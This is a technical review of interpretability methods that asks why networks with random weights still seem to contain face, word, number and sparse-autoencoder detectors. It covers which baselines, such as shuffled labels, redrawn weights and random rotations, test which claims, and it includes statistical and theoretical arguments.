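Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they tested in 2017, but they don't state in the text how many detectors it had. They do report that object and part detectors began to appear in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet learning to classify scenes after about 10,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, that is slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. They tracked the number of detectors for 2.4 million steps, although their baseline network stopped training at 300,000.

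The random weights therefore produced few object or part detectors, if any. The late appearance of the other detectors is good evidence that training produced them, at least as a group. Three more training runs from different random weights ended with similar numbers of detectors, so the count does not depend on one particular set of starting weights.

Some units matched their final label sooner. In the longer version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues describe a unit that matched "snowy mountain" by step 2,446. Two others first matched "road" and later "car" and "airplane". Units did not generally become texture or material detectors before they became object detectors.

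Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. One of these networks, trained to colour black-and-white pictures, had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent what the task requires. The colour result is weak support for this, because the network's input had no colour.

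### Why one search finds faces and the other finds no objects

Baek and colleagues found hundreds of face units in untrained AlexNets, whereas Network Dissection found object detectors only after thousands of training steps. These results are compatible because the two searches used very different standards for labelling a unit.

With 200 faces and 200 pictures of another category, a unit reaches p < 0.001 at an AUROC of about 0.60, which means that a random face activates it more strongly than a random picture from the other category only 60% of the time. Such a preference can be real but far too weak to produce an IoU above 0.04.

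The results also depend on what counts as a unit. Network Dissection treats a whole channel as one unit. Baek and colleagues found that positions within the same channel differed in their selectivity, even though they share a filter, and that no particular filter produced most of the face units. A filter that recognised faces wherever they appeared should produce selective units at many positions. These units seem to depend on where the parts of a centred face fall, although they tolerated some changes in the face's position, size and angle. Pooling a channel's positions would hide most of this dependence.

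The pictures differ too. Baek and colleagues' main set shows single objects in grey, while Network Dissection uses photographs of whole rooms and streets. When Baek and colleagues showed random networks ImageNet photographs, they found selective units for only 39 of the 1,000 classes, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. These classes tended to have a simple, consistent appearance. The more tightly a class's pictures clustered in the layer's activity, the more selective units it had (correlation 0.59), and classes below a certain level of clustering had none.

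### From dots to photographs

Trained and untrained networks also differ in how they respond to number when the pictures are realistic. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, made photorealistic scenes with varying objects and backgrounds. Networks trained on object recognition carried information about the number of objects despite these changes, but untrained networks did not and appeared to respond to simple visual statistics of the whole scene. Chapalain and colleagues therefore caution against using untrained networks as models of early number sense. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) also reports a difference between trained and untrained AlexNets on real-world scenes, and suggests that training helps because it teaches a network to separate objects from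 their background.

That fits the idea that untrained networks track the number of dots in a picture through cues like edge length. In a photograph, a single bicycle can have more edge length than five plates, so edge length no longer tracks the number of objects.

How much training on objects helps is less clear. The object-trained network of Brandes and colleagues was poor at judging number even with realistic objects. They note that their task used 16 closely spaced numbers, while Chapalain and colleagues used six that were further apart. They also report two findings from Chapalain and colleagues' study that count against the original search. Units selected with dot pictures did no better than guessing on realistic pictures, and number could be read more accurately from the rest of the layer when the number-selective units were left out.

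Untrained vision networks thus match labels that follow from a simple, repeated arrangement of light and dark, such as a centred face, a round flower or the number of dots on a plain background. The similar spellings that Gjølbye and colleagues found in an untrained network's activity belong to the same group. Untrained networks do much worse with labels whose examples look different from one another, including most ImageNet classes and the number of objects in a realistic scene. Whether an untrained network matches a label depends on the pictures a researcher uses to represent it, rather than on how abstract the label is, even though "face" and "number" sound more advanced than "chair".

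## What do they find in untrained language models?

Untrained vision networks match labels whose examples look alike. In text, many labels have identical examples. The token "vegetables", for instance, is the same input to a language model whether it comes from a recipe or a diet plan. An untrained language model should therefore match labels for particular words at least as easily as an untrained vision network matches a centred face.

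Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on random versions of Pythia, a family of language models whose initial weights are public.

### Five versions of each model

A Pythia model looks up a list of numbers, the embedding, for each token. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

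| Version | Weights of the layers | Embedding of a token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Initial | As they were before the first training step | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Redrawn | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Redrawn except embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Learned |
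| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers at every occurrence |

Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest, and 32 latents were active at a time. After training the SAEs on 100 million tokens, they drew 100 latents at random from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent was active. In the main test, fuzzing, it was given excerpts with some tokens marked and had to tell whether the marks were on the tokens where the latent was active. The score is an AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

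### Similar scores with and without training

In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the model with 70 million parameters, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained version narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. In the three smallest models, they also fell from the early layers to the late ones, but they did not decline overall in the model with 1 billion parameters.

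Heap and colleagues only plot the averages, but for the largest model they list the scores of two randomly chosen latents from every fourth layer, or 16 per version. Those scores average 0.85 for the trained model, between 0.84 and 0.87 for the three random versions, and 0.49 for the control.

Scoring too few latents does not by itself explain the overlap. The trained model's listed scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an average over 100 latents has a standard error of about 0.011, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.016. A gap of 0.05 would usually be visible.

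The result also held when Heap and colleagues varied the set-up. It changed little when they trained the SAEs on ten times as much text, which they tried in two models, or when they changed the number of latents in the 160-million-parameter model. They used five random seeds only for the smallest model. One version of that model took about an hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 70 hours for the largest.

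One of these checks suggests that the automated interpretability score can miss defects in an SAE. On the model with 1 billion parameters, they trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents, four of them active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the model's activity much less accurately than the normal SAEs, but their scores were similar. Some defects do lower the score, though. When they trained SAEs on just 1 million tokens, the scores fell sharply in the later layers.

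Reconstruction measures showed much the same pattern as the interpretability scores, with the random versions closer to the trained model than to the control. The two versions with redrawn weights were closer to the trained model than the version with the initial weights was. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights, and redrawing preserves the new size.

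The noise control serves the same purpose as shuffled labels in a permutation test. Because a token's embedding changes at every occurrence, the model's activity is almost unrelated to the text, and no description should predict it. The control's low scores therefore show that the scoring model can't produce good scores when there is nothing to predict. That rules out chance matches, and the random versions show how many of the remaining matches don't come from training.

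### Single words and abstract latents

Heap and colleagues expected the latents of trained and random models to differ in kind even where the scores agreed. To measure this, they took the excerpts on which a latent was most active and computed the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

It is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more of them. The listed values are evidently rescaled, because latents that are active on a different word in every excerpt have values of only about 0.5. Averages of the listed latents from the largest model, eight for each entry, show the pattern:

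| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Initial | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Redrawn | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Redrawn except embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy rises with depth in the trained model but stays low at every depth in the random versions, so their latents mostly respond to one token or a handful. The full samples show the same trends. Even among the few latents listed, nine of the 16 from the trained model have an entropy above 0.4, compared with none of the 48 from the random versions.

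The trained model's late-layer latents also score lower than those of the random versions. With eight latents per entry, this could be luck, but a real difference would make sense because a latent that responds to one word is easier to describe than one that responds to an idea. A researcher who picks the SAE with the highest average score may then be picking the one with the simplest latents.

Some of the listed latents from random versions are good detectors of a single word or symbol. One in layer 24 of the redrawn model responds to "vegetables" and scores 0.96. Another, in layer 28 of the version with learned embeddings, responds to the ampersand and scores 1.00. Others match a piece of a word regardless of meaning, such as "uter", which occurs in both "commuter" and "Duterte", the name of a former Philippine president. Some descriptions are little more than lists of unrelated words.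 One such list, "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", scores 0.92, so it may predict the latent's activity well even though the words don't form a recognizable concept.

The trained model also has single-word latents, such as one for "black" in layer 4. But a latent in layer 16 responds to the numbers in European street addresses, and the excerpts for one in layer 20 include the surnames of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie. The description of the first mentions only numbers used as identifiers, and the description of the second mentions only parts of surnames. Both descriptions are broader than the excerpts suggest, yet they score 0.96 and 0.90.

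Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy alone does not measure abstraction. The noise control's latents have high entropy because they respond to an arbitrary mixture of tokens. Entropy can also be too low, since a latent that responded to "bank" only in financial texts would have zero entropy even though it would have to use the context.

Entropy and score are more informative together than separately. In the random versions, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had high values of both, so they responded to many different tokens in a way that a description could predict. Such latents are better evidence of learning than a high average score.

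### How far to trust a single score

Several of the listed descriptions fit their latents badly but have high scores. In layer 24 of the initial model, one latent's excerpts all contain the token "Sant", as in "Santorini", but its description, which is about past-tense verb forms, scores 0.92. Another latent responds to "cou", as in "couple" and the French "Découvrir", but its description, "polite expressions of gratitude", scores 0.95. A third latent's description, "the verb 'apply'", looks accurate but scores only 0.70.

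These latents may also respond to tokens that don't appear in the listed excerpts, which would explain both the odd descriptions and the low score for "apply". The scoring model may also sometimes succeed without the description. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, says it gives the model five excerpts at a time in the related detection test. If fuzzing also presents several excerpts together, the model could pick out those with the same unusual token marked and guess that the marks are correct. This would raise the scores of single-token latents, and therefore of random networks.

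This explanation would also fit a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which reports that other interpretability researchers considered the result valid but partly due to the scoring method. That report is second-hand, and the listed examples don't settle the question. One test would be to score each latent with a description written for a different one. If the scores stayed well above 0.5, they would depend partly on something other than whether the description matches the latent.

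### What the comparison supports

Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to average scores, which they say do not by themselves show that an SAE has found learned features, even when they are high. They consider the usual measures useful but insufficient, and say that some latents of trained models clearly come from learned computation. They do not claim that the SAEs invent structure. A random network still transforms its input in a regular way, and an SAE's description of that transformation may be correct.

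The narrow conclusion is well supported, at least for the larger Pythia models. The latents of trained and random models still differ clearly in token entropy, so the two kinds of model do not contain the same latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that even when the network itself is trained, latents from an SAE with parts fixed at random values can score about as well on this kind of measure as learned latents (0.87 against 0.90).

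### One layer and a chessboard

Two earlier studies did find differences between trained and random models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer (the type of network behind most language models, including Pythia) with a single layer. According to Heap and colleagues, automated interpretability scores distinguished well between the trained transformer and a random one. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on records of chess games than from transformers with random weights.

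Small size may well explain the gap in the one-layer model, because Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models. They suggest that latents become more specific as SAEs get larger. This is plausible because a random model's latents can respond to one token each only if there are enough latents to cover the tokens. Pythia models distinguish about 50,000 tokens. The smallest model's SAE has fewer latents than that, while the largest model's has about five per token.

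But the small SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model count against this explanation, because they still had similar scores with only 4,096 latents, less than a tenth of the number of tokens. Either the number of latents matters less than it seems, or something else about small models lowers the scores of the random versions.

The studies also examined different parts of the network. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on the neurons inside the layer, whereas Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which contains the token's embedding directly. In a random model, the current token is therefore easier to identify from the residual stream. Nobody has varied the two factors separately in these experiments, so we don't know what caused the difference.

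The chess result has a more convincing explanation. Heap and colleagues point out that concepts in language often correspond to rare words. "Serendipitous", for example, is both a concept and a rare token or short sequence of tokens. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, has no token of its own in the record of a game. To detect one, a network has to combine many earlier moves to work out where the pieces are.

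The two studies also measured different things. Karvonen and colleagues compared latents with a fixed set of facts about the board, such as which piece stands on a given square. In the Pythia experiment, a language model could write any description that fit the latent, so a latent that responds to a single token could get a perfect score. Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model showed the same contrast between amino acids, which are single tokens, and biological labels, which depend on longer stretches of the protein. A random chess network might also get high automated scores if the descriptions could be as simple as "the move Nf3".

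Language models with random weights do well when a label follows from the current token and badly when it depends on how tokens combine. The free-description search mixes both kinds of label, and those that follow from the current token can dominate the average.

### Early probes on random encoders

Researchers using probes had met this problem years earlier. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues found that probes could read properties of sentences with surprising accuracy from encoders with random weights (an encoder is a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers). That year, Zhang and Bowman found that random encoders also did well on grammatical labels such as parts of speech, but no longer did when the probes had less training data.

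With many labelled examples, a probe can learn each word's usual part of speech, so the random network only has to preserve which word it received. With few examples, the probe is often tested on words that weren't in its training data. A trained network may represent a new noun much like the nouns the probe was trained on, but nothing would make a random network do so.

### Sentiment, grammar and geography

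*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, revised November 2026) turned such comparisons into a formal test. Its opening example is a copy of BERT with random weights that processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activity correlate with the sentiment of the reviews at p < 0.05, as expected when many directions are tested. The revised version says that these weak correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple testing. A probe on the same network also predicts sentiment better than guessing, and such a correction would not change this result.

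The researchers therefore compared probes on trained networks with probes on random ones, for three sets of labels:

| Label | Trained network | Random weights | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | All except the embeddings | Final layers |

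For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activity over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe on the averages. No layer of the trained model was distinguishable from the random copies, although its advantage over them grew in the later layers. A random network can do well here because a review's vocabulary reveals a lot about its sentiment, and averaging over the tokens roughly preserves information about which words appeared.

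For parts of speech, the probes predicted the label of each token in 500 sentences. The trained model was most accurate in its middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only these layers beat the random copies. Even they beat the random copies by much less than they beat always guessing the most common part of speech. This result shows that the test can detect learning when there is enough of it, which makes it a useful check on the sentiment result.

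In the third experiment, a probe was trained to predict the coordinates of places from the model's activity on their names. R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts, with 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. In the revised version, R² is 0.45 for the embeddings alone and 0.38 at the last layer after they pass through random layers. (The first version gave 0.12 for the embeddings and described 0.38 as a reduction from that, which can't be right.) Trained layers did slightly better than random ones early in the model and clearly better by the last layers.

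Much of the geographic information that a probe can find is therefore already in the embeddings, before the first layer. But the embeddings in this experiment are learned, so the 0.45 may itself result from training. The comparison measures only what the trained layers add to the embeddings. Measuring the effect of training on the whole model would also require random embeddings.

### Twenty random networks, or a hundred

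The first version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 20 random networks for each comparison. The p-value formula for permutation tests applies, so even if the trained network beats all 20, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is just low enough for one test at the 5% level. BERT has 12 layers, however, and a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests requires p to be at most 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. The revised version uses 100 random networks, which lowers the minimum to 1/101, or about 0.0099. This is still too high:

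| Random networks | Lowest possible p | Can a layer pass Bonferroni or Holm? | Can a layer pass Benjamini-Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | No | Only if all 12 layers have the lowest p |
| 100 | 0.0099 | No | Only if at least 3 layers pass together |
| 239 | 0.0042 | Yes | Yes |

The revised version argues that a small number of random networks is acceptable because the test is valid for any number and 20 are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Both points are correct for a single layer, but they don't help someone who tests 12 layers and wants to say which have learned something.

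With a Bonferroni correction, the minimum p-value would have been too high for any layer to pass, so the sentiment result would have been "not distinguishable" whatever the probes found. Some layers did pass for parts of speech, so the researchers can't have applied that correction there. If they also used the uncorrected 5% level for sentiment, the negative result is informative, and how much depends on the number of random networks.

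With 20 random networks, if just one does as well as the trained model, p rises to 2/21 ≈ 0.095, which is above the 0.05 threshold. If a trained layer is better than 95% of all possible random networks, the probability that at least one of 20 matches it is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, so the test would usually miss a fairly clear advantage. With 100 networks, a layer passes if no more than four match it, since (1 + 4)/101 ≈ 0.0495. If every layer fails, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer.

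That is much better evidence that training adds little to a sentiment probe's accuracy, but it doesn't show that training adds nothing. A layer that beats 90 of the 100 random networks still fails the test, with p of about 0.11, and the growing advantage in the later layers suggests that training may have some effect. With 1,000 sentences, a probe's accuracy is also uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, which is enough to hide a small improvement.

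More random networks would help, but the researchers could handle the 12 layers with less computation by comparing the trained network's highest accuracy in any layer with the highest accuracy of each random network. This is the same idea as keeping only the highest score in each shuffle. Because there is only one test, it needs no further correction, and 100 random networks are plenty. A positive result would show that the trained BERT has learned something about sentiment, but not in which layer.

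## Why do untrained networks contain detectors at all?

A sentiment probe can work on a BERT with random weights because those weights transform a sentence without erasing the information in it. Untrained networks also match labels because their architecture adds some structure and because, in a layer with thousands of units, a few will match a given label by chance.

### Random layers roughly preserve distances

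A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then sets negative results to zero (ReLU). In *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) proved that such a layer with random weights roughly preserves the distances between inputs if it is wide enough. They also proved that one can approximately reconstruct the input from the layer's output, as long as the inputs vary in far fewer ways than the layer has units.

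Their formula for distances had a sign error, which Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, corrected. For inputs x and y separated by an angle θ, the expected squared distance after the layer is

½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖(sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

The expected squared distance between the layer's outputs is always between a quarter and a half of the squared distance between its inputs. For example, if x has length 1 and y = −x, their squared distance is 4. No unit is active for both inputs, so the expected squared distance between the outputs is the sum of their expected squared lengths, ½ + ½ = 1, which is a quarter of 4.

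Among inputs of equal length, pairs that are closer before the layer also tend to be closer after it. If the examples of a label form a cluster in the input, as centred faces do, they will still form one in the output. But the layer doesn't make clusters clearer, because larger distances shrink more than smaller ones. Giryes and colleagues had concluded, because of a sign error, that distances within a class would shrink more than distances between classes, and so that random layers help to separate classes.

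Each additional layer also reduces the differences between inputs. By Giryes and colleagues' formula for angles, two inputs at right angles are 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result for language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activity at the last token, even before training. The distance between the two activity patterns is a smooth function of the weights, of a type that is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly small set of weights. The paper shows how to construct weights that separate the prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and random weights avoid the vanishingly small set with probability 1.

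Giving different outputs for different inputs guarantees that the information is present, but not that it is easy to read. A good password hash has the same property, yet no simple probe could read anything from its output. The rough preservation of distances is therefore more useful for explaining detectors.

### What convolution and skip connections add

A convolutional unit computes each position of its activation map from a small patch of the image, so the map keeps track of where things are, whatever the weights. It can also keep colour. On a patch of uniform colour with red, green and blue values r, g and b, a first-layer filter produces

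rA + gB + bC

where A, B and C are the sums of its weights for the three colours. If A and B are negative and C is positive, the filter responds most strongly to pure blue. With random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, one filter in eight has this pattern, or about 12 in a layer of 96. Edges and textures also affect the response, but much of a typical photograph is smooth, so many filters will show some colour preference without training.

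A transformer's residual stream, also called its skip connections, carries the embedding of the current word up through the network, even if the layers add only noise.

Suppose the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each of 12 layers adds an unrelated vector of the same length as the current word's embedding. The final state has a cosine similarity of 1/√13 ≈ 0.28 with that embedding (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). If the other words had 50,000 random embeddings, the one most similar to the final state would typically reach only 0.15. The current word is therefore easy to identify even after 12 layers of noise.

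Other words in the sentence have a weaker effect than the current token. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, but before training it usually weights them almost equally, and the average of 100 unrelated embeddings is only a tenth as long as one of them. This may be why most SAE latents in random transformers respond to a single token.

### How many random units detect a given word?

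Suppose a unit's activation depends only on the current word, and random weights give each word a score drawn independently from a normal distribution. As in Network Dissection, the unit counts as active on the top 0.5% of its activations. Roughly 20 English words each make up at least 0.5% of the text.

This word fills at least half of the active region if the words with higher scores make up no more than 0.25% of the text. With a large vocabulary, the share of the text with higher scores is about equal to the share of the normal curve above the word's own score. The word must therefore score in the top 0.25% of the curve, and the probability of that is 0.25%. A layer of 3,072 units, the size of a hidden layer in the smallest GPT-2, would contain

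3,072 × 0.0025 ≈ 8

detectors of the word without any training.

These matches are unlearned, because the chance comes from the random draw of the weights rather than the sampling of the text. They are also strong. For a word that makes up exactly 0.5% of the text, the overlap is at least 0.25% and the union at most 0.75%, so the IoU is at least 0.33.

Many more random units would pass Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. A word that makes up only 0.02% of the text can reach that cut-off if all its occurrences fall in the unit's active region. Several hundred English words are at least that common, so nearly every random unit would reach the cut-off for at least one of them.

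The calculation makes several simplifications:

- The normal curve itself doesn't matter, because only the order of the scores counts.
- Word frequencies are very uneven. If they follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is a tenth as common as the first, the probability is about 0.4%, which gives 12 detectors instead of eight.
- Scores are not independent if the embeddings come from a trained model. Similar words then have similar embeddings, so a unit with a high score for "cat" will tend to have one for "dog" too.
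- Context also affects real units. If it accounted for half of the variance in activation, a word that makes up exactly 0.5% of the text would need a score almost four standard deviations above the mean. The layer would then have about 0.1 detectors of it on average.

The last simplification matters most. It implies that such detectors should be common where a unit's activity depends mostly on the current word, and rare where it depends heavily on context.

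### How far does luck go with many latents?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a larger test of chance matches. In one experiment, the researchers fixed the encoder of an SAE at random values, so that each of its 73,728 latents responded to a random direction in a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder, which reconstructs the layer's activity. About 30% of the latents had an automated interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. For labels such as language and sentiment, the best single latent had an average accuracy of 65%, compared with 70% in a fully trained SAE.

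The large number of latents doesn't by itself explain these detectors. The paper's explanation is that among tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably correlate with a given concept by chance. But the layer has 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with any given direction. If the layer's activity varied equally in all directions, a latent with that alignment would classify a label with about 54% accuracy, even if the label had its own direction.

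The random latents did much better, presumably because the activity varies mostly along a few directions, some of them related to the labels. Gemma is a trained model, so training may have created those directions. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE needs little learning of its own to find matches, but it doesn't show how many matches an untrained model would have.

### Does a random network preserve sparse structure or create it?

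Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why SAEs on random transformers score so well. The input may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or the random layers may amplify or even create sparse structure.

An input has a sparse structure if it is a sum of a few items from a long list:

x = Dz + noise

Each column of D is the direction of one item, and z, which is mostly zeros, gives the amount of each item present. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

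Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

This has the same form, with WD as the new dictionary. The same entries of z are active, so an SAE could find the same items in the output as in the input. The argument is exact for matrix multiplication but doesn't cover ReLU. In practice, W must also leave the columns of D far enough apart for an SAE to distinguish them.

Random token embeddings are an extreme case of this structure. Each position has only one token, so z has a single 1 and the columns of D are the embeddings. Preserving this structure would produce latents for single tokens, which is mostly what Heap and colleagues found.

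To test the effect of ReLU, they passed artificial data through small random networks with one hidden layer. In the main experiment, each data point combined about five of 512 possible items in 256 dimensions. They trained SAEs on the data before and after it passed through the network. They did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse structure. On the original data, the SAEs recovered the true items almost perfectly when the penalty on activity was set correctly.

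The true items in the network's output are unknown, so Heap and colleagues measured how sparse an SAE's latents could be at a given accuracy of reconstruction. The structured data allowed much sparser latents than the noise before passing through the random network, but only slightly sparser ones afterwards. The random network seems to produce output that can be described fairly sparsely whatever the input, which supports the second hypothesis.

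They then tried real word vectors, including GloVe, which represents each word by up to 300 numbers based on the words that occur near it. GloVe vectors could be described with sparser latents than noise could, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data. Both the GloVe vectors and the noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. This experiment used a single random seed.

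Heap and colleagues leave open which hypothesis matters more in random transformers. Results from the small networks can't settle the question, because those networks had no attention or skip connections. Sparsity is also only a proxy for what the researchers want to explain. Even if a random network turns noise into something with a sparse description, there is no reason for the resulting latents to match words that a person would recognise.

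Preservation therefore seems the better explanation for matches with human labels. The noise control also supports this, since it had no consistent embeddings to preserve and scored no better than guessing. However, it used trained layers, so the corresponding test with random layers is missing. Amplification could still help by making the preserved items easier for an SAE to separate.

### Why a probe can fit almost any labels

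A probe combines all the units of a layer, so it can succeed for a reason that doesn't apply to single units. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways to label n points in d dimensions "yes" or "no" so that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups. His count holds wherever the points are, except in special arrangements such as three points in a plane through the origin when d is at least 3.

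Call the number C(n, d) and add one more point. Every labelling that worked before still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels if the boundary can pass exactly through that point, since a slight tilt either way then changes the label. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension, so there are C(n, d − 1) such labellings, and

C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

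Starting from one point, which has two possible labellings, this gives

C(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

When n is at most d, the sum equals 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. When n = 2d, it is exactly half of them. For BERT, whose layers have 768 numbers per token, the share falls steeply around that point:

| Labelled inputs | Share of all labellings a probe can fit |
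|---|---|
| 768 | 100% |
| 1,500 | 82% |
| 1,536 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 5% |
| 1,700 | 0.003% |

A probe on 1,000 sentences could therefore fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones, whether or not BERT was trained, so its accuracy on those sentences is not evidence of what BERT encodes. On new sentences, a probe fitted to random labels would do no better than guessing. When a probe on a random network succeeds on new inputs, as in the sentiment experiment, the network must have preserved relevant information.

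For a single unit, we can adjust only the threshold and which side of it counts as positive, so the unit can produce just 2n labellings of n inputs. For 100 inputs, a search through 3,072 units covers at most 614,400 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings. If the labels are random, the search has practically no chance of finding a perfect match, whereas a probe on the same 3,072 units is certain to find one. A good match from a single unit is therefore much harder to explain by flexibility than a good match from a probe.

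Random layers can also let a probe detect more labels by adding dimensions. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) proved that two random ReLU layers, if wide enough, let a flat boundary separate any two classes that are at least a minimum distance apart. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proved a similar result for a single layer.

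This doesn't contradict Gulcu and Güngör, because a boundary can exist even if the classes are no further apart than before. The guaranteed gap between the classes can be tiny, and the width that Dirksen and colleagues require grows very quickly as the classes get closer together, so their theorem guarantees little about a real layer with a few thousand units.

### Labels that random weights do not supply

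The word calculation gives a very different answer for a category. Suppose the category "animal" covers 20 words, each making up 0.025% of the text, for a total of 0.5%. To fill half of a unit's active region, ten of the 20 words would have to score in the top 0.25%. If the words' scores are independent, the probability of this is about 2 in 10²¹, so no realistic layer would contain such a unit.

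A weak match is much more likely. Two animal words in the active region give an IoU of 0.053, which passes the 0.04 cut-off. About 11 of 3,072 random units would have at least two. A study with that cut-off could therefore report about 11 animal detectors in an untrained layer, even though around 90% of the words in a typical detector's active region would have nothing to do with animals.

A random layer can match a category strongly only if the category's examples are already similar in the input, as centred faces are. Animal words may be similar enough when the embeddings come from a trained model. But "bank" has the same embedding whether it means a financial institution or the side of a river, so the embedding can't separate the two senses.

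Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, provide evidence of what untrained vision networks lack. They recorded the activity of 162 vision models on 22,248 pictures of objects and measured how similar each model's activity was for every pair of pictures. They summarised each model's similarities in 50 dimensions, each giving every picture a weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red things.

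A dimension's universality score measures how closely it matches its counterparts in the other models, corrected for chance using shuffled pictures. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. For each dimension in a sample, raters looked at the 64 pictures with the highest weights. Among the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped pictures at least partly by object or meaning, and only 4% had no recognisable theme, compared with 78% of the least universal.

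Untrained networks, like raw pixels and random noise, scored near the bottom of the scale. These networks therefore lack most of the object categories that trained models share, even though they receive the same pictures. The score measures only agreement with trained models, so untrained networks may still have recognisable dimensions of other kinds. Each dimension also summarises a whole layer, so individual units could still have a weak preference for faces or flowers.

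## Which baseline tests which claim?

Comparing a network with an untrained copy shows whether training affected the match between a unit and a label. Testing whether single units are the right place to look requires a different baseline, and testing whether an SAE found anything that random directions would miss requires a third.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | What beating it shows |
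|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network's activity and the frequency of each label | The link between inputs and labels | The association is not a chance match |
| Fresh initialization | The architecture and the inputs | Everything learned, including embeddings and the size of the weights | Training strengthened the match in some way |
| Redrawn weights, matched scale | The architecture, the inputs, and the mean and variance of the weights | The learned arrangement of the weights | The arrangement matters, not just the size |
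| Redrawn weights, trained embeddings | The same, plus what the model learned about each token by itself | What the layers learned | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| Noise inputs | The trained layers | Any stable link between a token and the model's activity | The score depends on the text and not only on the scoring method |
| Random rotation of a trained layer | All the information in the layer | The layer's own axes | Single units match labels better than arbitrary directions do |
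| Random dictionary | The trained network and the number of latents | The directions an SAE learned | Training the SAE found better latents than chance |

A match can beat some of these baselines but not others. Simon and Zou's amino-acid latents would easily beat shuffled labels, but they don't beat random weights. If training had spread information about airplanes evenly over a layer, the best unit might beat random weights but do no better than a rotated unit.

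### Rotating a trained layer

A unit is one direction among many in a layer's activity. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the held-out images that most activated a unit with those that most activated a random direction (a random weighted sum of the layer's units). In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results. They concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

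Their evidence was a few rows of top-scoring images, with no score or count. The images that score highest on any direction tend to produce similar activity in the layer, so in a trained network they often show similar things.

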